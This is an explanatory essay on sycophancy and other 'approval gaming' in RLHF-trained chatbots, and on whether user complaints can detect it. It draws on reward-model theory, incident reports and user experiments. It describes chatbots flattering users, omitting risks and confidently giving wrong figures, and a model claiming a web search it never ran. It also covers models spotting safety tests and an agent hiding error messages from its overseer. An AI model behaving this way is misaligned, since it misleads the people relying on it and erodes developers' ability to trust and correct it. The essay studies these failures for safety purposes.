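# Which kinds of approval gaming large numbers of users can notice

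## What approval gaming is, and how public use is supposed to expose it

Companies train AI chatbots partly by having people judge answers and making the kinds of answer they liked more common. Approval gaming is behaviour that this training has rewarded and that raises people's approval of an answer without making the answer better. Its best-known form is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, whether through praise or through agreement with what they say or do. An answer can also win approval by sounding right when it is wrong, or by leaving out disappointing information. Developers commonly argue that public use reveals a system's faults. How well it reveals approval gaming depends on who can notice it.

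### One request, four answers

Suppose a woman who wants to open a coffee shop pastes her business plan into a chatbot and asks for a review. Her fixed costs are $12,000 a month, her average sale is $6, and the ingredients for each sale cost $2. She plans to spend all her savings fitting out the shop. She also writes that her house is safe if the shop fails, because she has set up a company.

The chatbot might call the plan visionary. She can recognise this as flattery, and so can a friend who knows nothing about business, because the excessive praise is visible in the reply and the plan is ordinary.

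Or it might agree that the company protects her house. Landlords who let to new companies often ask the owner for a personal guarantee, in which case the company protects very little. A commercial lawyer would notice the mistake at once, but she probably won't, because she already believed her house was protected.

It might confidently give her a formula showing that she breaks even at 2,000 sales a month, which is $12,000 divided by $6. But each sale leaves only $4 after ingredients, so the right figure is 3,000. Anyone who carefully redoes the calculation can find the mistake, but she asked partly to avoid doing it herself.

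Or it might produce a sensible review of the menu, prices, staffing and marketing, with no false statements, but never mention that the plan leaves no cash for the months before the shop breaks even. This is omission, which means leaving out a caveat, risk or contrary finding that a competent and candid adviser would have given. An accountant might well raise the cash shortage first, but nothing in the answer would alert the user to it.

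The flattery is user-visible gaming, which an ordinary user can recognise from the answer itself, without special knowledge. The false comfort about the house, the wrong break-even figure and the missing warning about cash are expert-visible gaming, which only someone with the relevant knowledge, or with time to check sources, can recognise. The break-even figure is a borderline case, since a user who keeps books for a living would count it as user-visible. An expert may never see the review, however. If the user takes it to an accountant, someone able to spot the missing cash warning will read it. If she signs the lease that afternoon instead, it becomes unchecked gaming, which nobody able to recognise it ever examines.

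All of this supposes that training on approval rewarded such answers. Nobody can tell that from reading one of them.

### How approval gets into training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings and gives each answer a score r. In the most common version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

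Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to behaviour in the ideal case. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. To use invented numbers, if 20% of the original model's reviews flatter, and flattering reviews score one point higher than candid ones, the share of flattering reviews rises to about 40% with β = 1 and about 83% with β = 3. This happens even though no step in the procedure aims at flattery, because training amplifies whatever goes along with a high score, and the score reflects the raters' judgements.

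Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreeing with the error scored higher on average. When they then sampled several replies and kept the top-scoring one, agreement went up on those prompts and down on the rest. So training on approval pushed towards correcting the user on most of the tested prompts, and towards sycophancy on the others.

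Raters may favour an answer that agrees with the user because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter much, raters should favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves. They do not test this, but it bears directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies, where the person judging the answer always wrote the prompt.

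Developers do train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. In April 2025 it released an update to its GPT-4o model that added the thumbs ratings to these signals, then withdrew it within days for sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

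Meta went further and trained directly on live users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot will get a heart emoji. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3, next to 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety) and compared them in an A/B test, a trial that gives some users a new version and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, but the tone became bubblier and scores for helpfulness and safety slipped. When pushed too far, the training produced a model that kept closing with "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart after a warm goodbye. Few examples of approval gaming are this clear,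 since the sign-off does nothing for the user, any user can see it, and it is known to come from the training on hearts.

### The argument for learning from public use

Deployment-based detection means learning about a system's faults from public use, through complaints, ratings, published examples or analysis of conversations. It is one half of a strategy that OpenAI calls iterative deployment; the other half is giving society time to adapt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement of the idea, favoured a gradual transition so that people could work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves continuously rather than in one jump, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*,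 called the strategy "one of the most important things we've figured out". As OpenAI's chief executive, he has an obvious interest in a principle that recommends releasing products. He also wrote that it is not meant as the company's only safety strategy, so the claim to assess is only that public use reveals many faults early.

One good reason to hold that position is the variety of public use. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025, "across every culture and context", and no testing team can imagine everything that so many different people will ask.

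Laboratory tests also have defects that more of the same testing would not fix. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) list three: test suites cover too few uses, their prompts are deliberately drawn from the more difficult ones people type, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. When asked whether it was in a test, one model identified the standard safety tests as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

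Public use can also expose faults that are too rare to show up in a typical test set. GPT-5.1 would use its browser tool as a calculator and then tell users that it had run a web search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". In the later GPT-5.4, they measured it in about 35 of every 100,000 sampled replies. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 typical prompts would probably contain no cases, while a million conversations would contain about 350. To predict such faults before release, they take real conversations with an older model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour far better than a standard set of difficult prompts did (92% against 54% on the categories where both methods apply). Even so, its forecast for the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

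In practice, too, users have noticed problems that tests missed. In August and September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that three infrastructure bugs had been degrading Claude's answers. The company concedes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", and credits users' examples with helping to isolate the causes.

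Williams and colleagues observe of their own method that, once the conversations are representative, finding misbehaviour depends largely on having enough of them and on having an audit sensitive enough to spot the fault. Public use almost completely meets the first requirement but does much less for sensitivity, which is the weak point in the argument. A million people who would each overlook the missing cash reserve are no more likely to catch it than one such person, but a group that large will include some accountants. The argument therefore depends on how much those few can do for everyone else.

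### From a bad answer to a developer who knows about it

A developer can learn from a user's experience only if the user notices a fault, attributes it to the system rather than to chance or themselves, and reports it. The developer must then be able to tell the report from noise.

Sociologists of law drew up a similar list for injuries and lawsuits. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (2024), the online reissue of a paper from 1980–81, traces how a victim comes to perceive an injury ("naming"), holds somebody responsible for it ("blaming"), and then makes a demand ("claiming"). It stresses that this process can stop at any stage. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of the number of injuries. Complaints about chatbots are a poor measure of problems for the same reason, and developers also face the difficulty of reading them.

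The grades of visibility matter most for noticing, but users may notice a fault and not object to it. The coffee-shop owner may see that the chatbot is flattering her and enjoy it. Training on approval will also have removed much of what raters disliked, so the remaining faults should tend to be ones that people overlook or don't mind.

Users are most likely to miss the cause of a harm when the harm comes late. If the shop runs out of money in its eighth month, its owner will think of the rent, the weather or her own mistakes before she thinks of a paragraph missing from a review she read a year earlier. Immediate failures can also be hard to trace. With one of Anthropic's bugs, the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, which looks like bad luck to a user.

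Most users don't report what they think of a response. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. Users may well complain at a different rate, but the figure suggests how rarely they give voluntary feedback. When they do, the feedback can mislead, since a thumbs-up for a flattering review rewards the flattery instead of exposing it.

Developers can find it hard to recognise a fault from users' complaints. Anthropic's first bug began on 5 August 2025 and affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Users complained early that month, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. Its privacy rules, though reasonable, also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic described a similar difficulty in the spring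 of 2026, when neither its staff's use nor its tests initially reproduced the problems users reported. None of these faults had anything to do with approval. A review that is slightly too kind would be much harder to notice than the bug that could put Thai characters into an English answer, and even that bug ran for eight days before Anthropic rolled it back.

The steps need to succeed only once for each kind of gaming, so one well-documented complaint can expose a pattern that affected millions of conversations. A developer can also analyse conversations directly, as Williams and colleagues do with automated graders, instead of waiting for a user to notice a problem. Detection then depends on whether the grader can recognise the fault.

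Coverage is the share of a system's approval gaming that a given means of detection would reveal, measured by frequency or by harm. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 90 of every 100 gamed answers are flattery and 10 omit a serious risk, and users expose all the flattery but none of the omissions. Coverage by frequency is then 90%, but if the omissions cause 80% of the harm, coverage by harm is 20%.

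### When an error is gaming

The wrong break-even figure may have nothing to do with approval, since a model can misread the plan and divide by the wrong number. The figure is gaming only if training rewarded that sort of answer because raters approved of it, for instance if they tended to prefer a definite wrong number to a hedged right one. The same test applies to the missing cash reserve, which might reflect a gap in the model's knowledge of how small businesses fail.

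Reading answers is not enough to separate the two. Shapira and colleagues call an answer sycophantic only if it agrees with a false belief the user has signalled, which excludes mistakes the model makes without that cue. Asking the same question with and without the user's hint can show that the hint changed the answer. To show that approval rewarded the change, researchers have to examine which answers the reward model scores highly, or retrain the model with more and less weight on approval, as Han and colleagues did. Outsiders can rarely do either with commercial systems.

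Most studies of what people miss measure errors without identifying their cause. Their findings about what people notice still apply to approval gaming, because readers see only the answer, and someone who overlooks a missing risk will do so whatever caused the omission. Their error counts do not show how common gaming is, because gaming could account for a large or small share of the errors. Detection rates measured on ordinary mistakes are also likely to overstate how often people notice gamed errors, because training on approval favours errors that convince people, and these may be harder to spot than accidental ones.

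## Theory: what a large number of users can and cannot detect

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality, and the same sorting helps with chatbot answers. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before they pay, from experience goods, which buyers can judge only by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as the respective examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers without expertise often cannot judge even after using them. Car repairs are the standard example. If a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the car runs, and its owner can't tell that she overpaid.

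### When a reader can judge an answer

Chatbot users often pay nothing, so relying on an answer is their equivalent of buying a product. Praise is a search quality, because the coffee-shop owner who reads that her plan is visionary can discount the compliment before she does anything. Faulty code is mostly an experience quality, since the user runs the program and it crashes. Medical and legal analysis is mostly a credence quality, because a patient who accepts a wrong explanation of a blood test and goes on feeling fine can't tell from this whether the explanation was right.

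These labels fit parts of an answer better than whole answers. Nelson wrote of search and experience "qualities" in *Advertising as Information*, and *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommended applying the terms to attributes instead of goods. In code, for example, a user sees a crash on the first run, but a security hole doesn't change how the program runs, so it is a credence quality until somebody exploits it. The review of the coffee shop likewise mixes praise that the owner can judge at once, a break-even figure that a few months of bookkeeping would show to be wrong, and a legal assurance that she may never have reason to test.

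Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways a seller can exploit a customer who lacks expertise. Undertreatment is doing a simple job when the customer needs a thorough one. Overtreatment is doing an expensive job when a cheap one would have been enough, and overcharging is doing the cheap job but billing for the expensive one. Omission is closest to undertreatment, because the owner needed a review that covered cash reserves and got one that covered menus and staffing instead.

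Markets sometimes keep such sellers honest, but only under certain conditions. Every earlier model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer survey assumes either that customers can verify which service the seller performed or that a liability rule protects them from a service too small to fix the problem. Drivers can partly verify a repair by asking for the replaced part, which someone who knows cars can inspect. A chatbot user can ask for sources and working, but these help only if she or someone else checks them. She also usually has no warranty.

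### When raters see only part of what happened

Training on approval can produce behaviour that resembles cheating, without any intent to cheat, if the people giving approval see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of how this happens.

In their setting, an AI agent carries out a task, and its behaviour has a true value G to the human. The human sees only observations, such as a log file. She assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced them, and her rating is the probability-weighted average of their values. This apparent value is G_obs. Standard RLHF treats her ratings as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise G_obs, which measures how good the work looks.

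She can overestimate the work, by max(0, G_obs − G), or underestimate it, by max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with one that would truly be best for her. An agent shows deceptive inflation if its policy looks better to her than the best policy and makes her overestimate more on average. It shows overjustification if its policy makes her underestimate less on average than the best policy would but is truly worse for her. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gave Filan a household example of each in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child told to clean the house commits deceptive inflation by sweeping dirt under the couch. He commits overjustification by carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, which slows the cleaning and interrupts their television.

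In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on such cards. The attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 11 to the user, a failure reported in the log is worth −4, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user would rather know about it.

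If the log contains nothing about CUDA, she cannot tell a hidden failure from a decision not to try. Suppose she gives each a probability of one half. A silent log then looks worth ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1 = −2. The agent's three options compare as follows:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
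| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects hiding errors because it looks best, although showing them is actually better. Hiding errors looks better only when there is a failure, which appears to be worth −2 if hidden and −4 if reported. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5.

A more suspicious user fixes this only if she is suspicious enough. Lang and colleagues show that she rewards hiding unless the probability she gives to a silent log concealing a failure exceeds 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for concealment. Here r is 1, so the threshold is about 83%, and a user who believes that three in four silent logs conceal a failure will still train her agent to conceal failures.

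An evaluator who is too suspicious can also lead RLHF to select the wrong policy. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%. The agent should now stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but she sees a silent log and values it at −4.4. Trying the installation with errors shown is worth only −2.5, and she values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail and stopping would be better. This is called overjustification. Whenever the policy that looks best differs from the truly best one in this way, the paper's main theorem guarantees at least one of the two failures, provided that each state of the world always produces the same observation.

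Training works somewhat better when the procedure accounts for what raters can and cannot see. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the learning procedure. The agent then chose the best policy in three of them but kept hiding errors in the 50% example. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of ratings could show that the user valued the two differently.

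The coffee-shop review that never mentions cash works like the silent log. Its reader cannot tell whether paying with cash is fine or is a problem that the review left out. If she leans towards assuming it is fine, she rates the review higher than one that mentions the problem.

The theory shows the direction of the incentive but gives little evidence of how far real chatbots follow it. Its examples have a few possible outcomes, a single rater whose choices follow a formula, and training that finds the policy with the best ratings. The theory also shows that if raters knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly, their average ratings would be correct even if they saw nothing of the individual run. Knowledge of a system's general habits can therefore make up for not seeing what happened in a particular case, and public use is one possible source of that knowledge.

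### A model of complaints

Suppose a developer tries to learn those habits by counting complaints. The numbers below are illustrative, though the reporting rate of 1 in 1,000 matches the share of Meta AI messages that received a heart. Each week, 10 million conversations contain flattery and another 10 million contain a subtle error, such as the false comfort about the house. The expected number of reports is the number of affected conversations multiplied by the chances that a user notices the fault, attributes it to the system, and reports it.

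| | Flattery | Subtle error |
|---|---|---|
| Affected conversations a week | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Users who notice | 20% | 0.05% (1% could judge it, and 5% of those check) |
| Those who attribute it to the system | 50% | 50% |
| Those who then report it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reports a week | 1,000 | 2.5 |

Users also send 10,000 complaints a week about other things. If people complain independently of one another, this number varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 100, the square root of 10,000. The flattery adds 10 standard deviations, which would be obvious in a plot of the weekly totals, but the subtle error adds only 0.025 standard deviations, which is too little to notice.

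More traffic helps only slowly, because it also brings more of every other complaint. If traffic grows by a factor k, reports of the subtle error grow to 2.5k, but the standard deviation of the background also grows, to 100√k. The signal is then 0.025√k standard deviations. To reach 3, a common threshold for taking a fluctuation seriously, k must be 14,400, which means 144 billion affected conversations a week, or about 18 for every person alive. Accumulating enough reports at the original traffic would take 14,400 weeks, roughly 277 years.

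Changing the other numbers helps more than adding traffic. Making users 120 times as likely to notice the error, so that 6% of them do, would help as much as 14,400 times the traffic. Sorting the complaints by subject also helps. If only 100 of the 10,000 unrelated complaints concern law, and the developer counts legal complaints separately, the standard deviation is 10 and the error raises the count by 0.25 standard deviations. That is still too small to detect, but 144 times the traffic would now be enough.

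The square-root rule makes detection look easier than it is, because complaints do not arrive independently. An outage or a newspaper story sets off many at once. If such events make the weekly total swing by 5%, or 500 complaints, the flattery adds only about 2 standard deviations and the subtle error about 0.005. Extra traffic barely improves either figure, because a 5% swing grows in proportion to traffic.

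Counting complaints also detects only changes. A fault present at release adds complaints to every weekly total from the first, so it never makes the totals jump. The developer would need a comparable system without the fault to know that the number of complaints was too high.

### Where the model fails

The model only counts complaints, but a single complaint can include proof of the error. With an average of 2.5 reports of the subtle error a week, the chance of at least one in any given week is about 92%. If a commercial lawyer attaches the answer and a standard lease that contains a personal guarantee, her report is better evidence than many vague ones. Detection then depends less on statistics than on whether anyone reads her report. Staff who read one complaint in a hundred would see a report of the subtle error about once every 40 weeks, and a reader who knows no more law than the coffee-shop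 owner could easily mistake it for a difference of opinion.

Publishing the example avoids that queue, because anyone can then examine it. This works best for faults that many people can confirm. Thousands of readers can see that a compliment is absurd or a sum is wrong, but it takes another lawyer to confirm that an account of company law is mistaken. Even a perfect example does not show how common the fault is.

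Having many lawyers and accountants among the users helps detection less than one might expect, because people often ask a chatbot about what they don't know, though some deliberately test it on what they do know. An accountant may ask about her lease and a lawyer about her tax return, and then neither can judge the answer.

Experts may also receive better answers than everyone else. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which an average person was one third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians may be healthier or less willing to have surgery, so the gap does not prove that surgeons treat informed patients differently. If they do, though, informed patients do little to protect the rest. Something similar could happen with chatbots even if the model isn't trying to treat experts differently. An accountant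 who asks for a review will probably mention cash reserves and get a reply that discusses them, while people who don't know to ask get the flawed reply. A model could also learn to game approval only with a few susceptible users.

Users can also discover approval gaming through its consequences. This works well for experience qualities, because a user whose code crashes will go back and complain. But outcomes are poor evidence about credence qualities. Emons points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were sound, so working brakes don't show that the replacement was needed. Nor does a toothache prove that the dentist neglected anything, because the tooth may have been perfect at the last check-up. Delay is a particular problem with AI, since the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the coffee-shop review by the time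 the shop runs out of money.

Shared blind spots are the most serious difficulty, and adding more users does not reduce them. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If each user's rating equals the truth plus a shared bias b plus an individual error with standard deviation s, the average of n independent ratings is off by b plus a random error of about s/√n. In the CUDA example, a hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2. If individual ratings vary by 10 points, 100 raters will estimate its value to within about 1 point and 10,000 raters to within about 0.1, but both groups will be estimating −2. Lang and colleagues prove their result for unlimited comparison data, so collecting more of the same ratings would not solve the problem. Approval gaming is also likely to be concentrated in these blind spots, because training has already made the errors that raters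 catch rarer.

### What drug-safety reporting can and cannot find

Medicine has relied on deployment-based detection for about six decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send regulators reports of suspected side effects, and analysts look for drugs with unusually many reports of a particular condition. Many of those who report are trained professionals, who should be better than chatbot users at recognising a fault.

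Even so, most side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was lower, at 85%, in studies that followed a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, but it was 95% in hospital studies of serious reactions generally. Health professionals are part of the reason. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to their knowledge and attitudes.

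Six reports for every hundred harms is still a much higher rate than in the complaint model, where one flattering conversation in 10,000 leads to a report, and one subtle error in 4 million. Drug regulators can often manage with 6% because a few reports of an unusual illness are enough to draw attention. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year, and a certain liver disease normally affects one of them. If the drug causes 20 more cases, a doctor who sees one will wonder about the cause, and a handful of reports will stand out. If the drug also adds 500 heart attacks to the normal 5,000, it causes 25 times as many heart attacks as liver cases, but each doctor sees an elderly patient with a heart attack, which needs no special explanation.

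Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold for arthritis from 1999, is the best-known case of this kind. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). A trial submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000 found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The usual explanation at the time was that naproxen protects the heart. The FDA added a warning to the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a second trial found twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events on Vioxx as on a placebo (FDAnews, *Vioxx Mechanisms Leading to Increased Cardiovascular Risks Unclear*).

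Reports from patients and doctors played little part in that decision. On the day of the withdrawal, Merck's head of research told analysts that the worldwide reporting system had turned up nothing of concern. Steven Galson of the FDA said that separating drug-related heart disease from the millions of ordinary cases each year was "almost impossible", according to Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004). Both men had reason to stress the system's limits, since the other explanation was that they had overlooked something in it.

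Later research partly supports them. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) applied a standard statistical test, quarter by quarter, to the World Health Organization's international collection of reports. Reports of heart attacks on Vioxx crossed the threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. The collection eventually held 2,422 such reports, about 93% of which described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported afterwards. The argument for learning from public use requires complaints to reveal the fault, but in this case the complaints were prompted by publicity about it.

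By contrast, *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the side effects reported for Vioxx from its introduction in 1999, and that physicians filed most of the early reports. Patadia and colleagues list only three narrow diagnostic terms in their search, and plain "myocardial infarction" is not among them, which may explain some of the difference between the two findings. If *Reverse translation* is right, the reports contained a usable signal, and the failure was that nobody acted on it.

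Medical records would probably have revealed the risk sooner. In European health databases covering about 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found a strong association from the third quarter of 2000, four years before it appeared in the WHO reports. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared British patients' Vioxx use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier months, and could detect the risk after two years of sales. A second method, which compared these patients with others who had taken Vioxx, needed three years. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attack rose by 18.5% while Vioxx was on the market, closely tracking prescriptions. Patadia and colleagues concede that their method does not correct for other differences between users and non-users. The researchers in all three studies also knew which danger to look for,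 whereas an analyst in 2001 would have had to pick this association out of thousands of others.

Records have an advantage because a hospital records a heart attack whether or not anyone suspects the drug, and the comparison happens later. In the invented example, 500 extra heart attacks bring the total to 7 standard deviations above the normal 5,000 in a count of all heart attacks, but they may not be detectable in a count of only those that a doctor blames on the drug.

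Approval gaming can likewise be distinctive or a small change in something common. Absurd praise is distinctive, like the Thai characters that one of Anthropic's bugs could put into English answers, and users can report both without expertise. But if a chatbot agrees with people slightly more often, or mentions a risk slightly less often, users can miss the change even though this gaming is visible to them. The model's figure of 20% for flattery therefore applies only to blatant flattery.

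Chatbot developers have records too, but a conversation log rarely shows the harm that followed, such as a heart attack in the Vioxx case. A log might include the chatbot's review of a business plan but not the shop's later closure. Developers can, however, run A/B tests far more cheaply than Merck could run clinical trials. The placebo trial settled the Vioxx question because its doctors counted heart attacks, whereas an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings would miss any harm its users don't notice.

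## Experiments on praise and agreement: do people notice?

In the complaint model, one user in five notices flattery and hardly anyone notices a subtle error. Those figures were invented, but researchers have since run experiments in which people used chatbots that flattered them or agreed with them too readily. In some, participants mostly missed the sycophancy or preferred it, while in others they noticed it and trusted the chatbot less. Treating praise and agreement separately helps make sense of these conflicting results.

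### Why praise is easier to see than agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguish sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. Sycophantic agreement means that the model repeats a user's wrong answer. If the user's answer is right, repeating it is genuine agreement. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they use questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user's answer is right. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5, the reply contains both kinds of sycophancy.

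These definitions suggest why a user might notice sycophantic praise but miss sycophantic agreement. She can recognise "you are brilliant" as flattery without knowing y*, but to recognise sycophantic agreement she needs to know y*, which she has just got wrong. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that sycophantic and genuine agreement can look identical in the output. Milder praise is less clear-cut, because judging whether "a strong plan" is too generous takes some idea of how strong the plan is.

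Praise and agreement are also separable inside models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged these numbers over examples that showed it and over examples that didn't, and used the difference between the two averages as the behaviour's "direction". In the early layers of the openly available model Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout.

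They then added each direction to the model's internal numbers while it was answering. Adding the sycophantic agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most. The effects were less separate in a smaller Llama model, where the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 39 points and that of another behaviour by 8.

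A developer could therefore respond to complaints about flattery by removing the praise but not the agreement. Complaints would fall, but the fault that users find harder to see would remain. The experiments show only that this is possible. Most of the evidence on praise comes from short, artificial examples. Ordinary retraining is also much less precise than adding a chosen direction, so it might well reduce both behaviours at once.

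### Students who debugged with an agreeable chatbot

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested agreement that came with little overt flattery. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave each two faulty programs to fix, one that predicted people's incomes and another that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted mistakes, such as not adjusting for one group in the data being ten times as large as the other. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each, without being told that the chatbots differed.

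Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions read each question and gave the chatbots a list of the student's likely misconceptions. One chatbot was told to affirm the student's beliefs, even wrong ones, and never correct them. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected the listed misconceptions. In a trial on 80 questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge found the agreeable chatbot more validating 90% of the time and more accurate 23% of the time. On 80 questions without a misconception, the judge found no significant difference in validation or accuracy.

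The agreeable chatbot made the students much less successful at repairing the program. On a scale from 0% (the faulty program) to 100% (a fully repaired one), they averaged 49% with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% average was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely.

The students' beliefs help to explain the gap. Before and after each session, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Where they had started out wrong, only the correcting chatbot moved their ratings towards the truth. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly, so the main effect was on students' confidence in the correct ones.

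The students also relied on the two chatbots about equally often and brought misconceptions to both at similar rates. But in about 47% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, students over-relied on it, meaning they changed the code on bad advice, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. One student spent several turns fixing errors in irrelevant code that the chatbot had endorsed, and later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

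Even so, the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. A sample of 24 could easily hide a modest difference, but the ratings showed no sign of a difference as large as the gap in results. The students did report more alternative ideas, more engagement and more improvement in the program with the correcting chatbot. They could see the improvement because the program displayed its own performance scores. So they had some sense that the work had gone better, but they didn't conclude that one chatbot was more reliable. One student marked the correcting chatbot down because it said, correctly, that the program was overfitting, which means learning quirks of its training data. The student never believed it.

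In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another 5 noticed a difference but attributed it to the depth, formatting or tone of the replies. Only 7 described anything like sycophancy, such as a chatbot that reinforced their ideas or offered no alternatives. Bo and colleagues report that 71% did not notice the sycophancy, but that figure includes the 5 who noticed a difference and attributed it to something else. With so few students, the proportion of similar people who would recognise the sycophancy could plausibly be from 15% to 49%.

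Some students blamed themselves for what the chatbot did. One thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because they had chosen their questions badly. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it an open question. Users who think this way have no reason to complain about the chatbot.

The design probably exaggerates the harm that ordinary chatbots do. Few commercial products are instructed never to correct anyone, and the list of misconceptions made the other chatbot unusually good at correcting. The researchers also encouraged students to share their own theories, which gave the chatbot more to agree with. Such a stark contrast should have been easier to notice than the sycophancy of a normal product, and the chatbots' tone was not perfectly matched, which gave students another clue. Most still missed it. However, 15 minutes is a short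 time to learn a chatbot's habits, and because each chatbot came with a different program, students could easily mistake a difference between chatbots for a difference between tasks.

### Advice about quarrels

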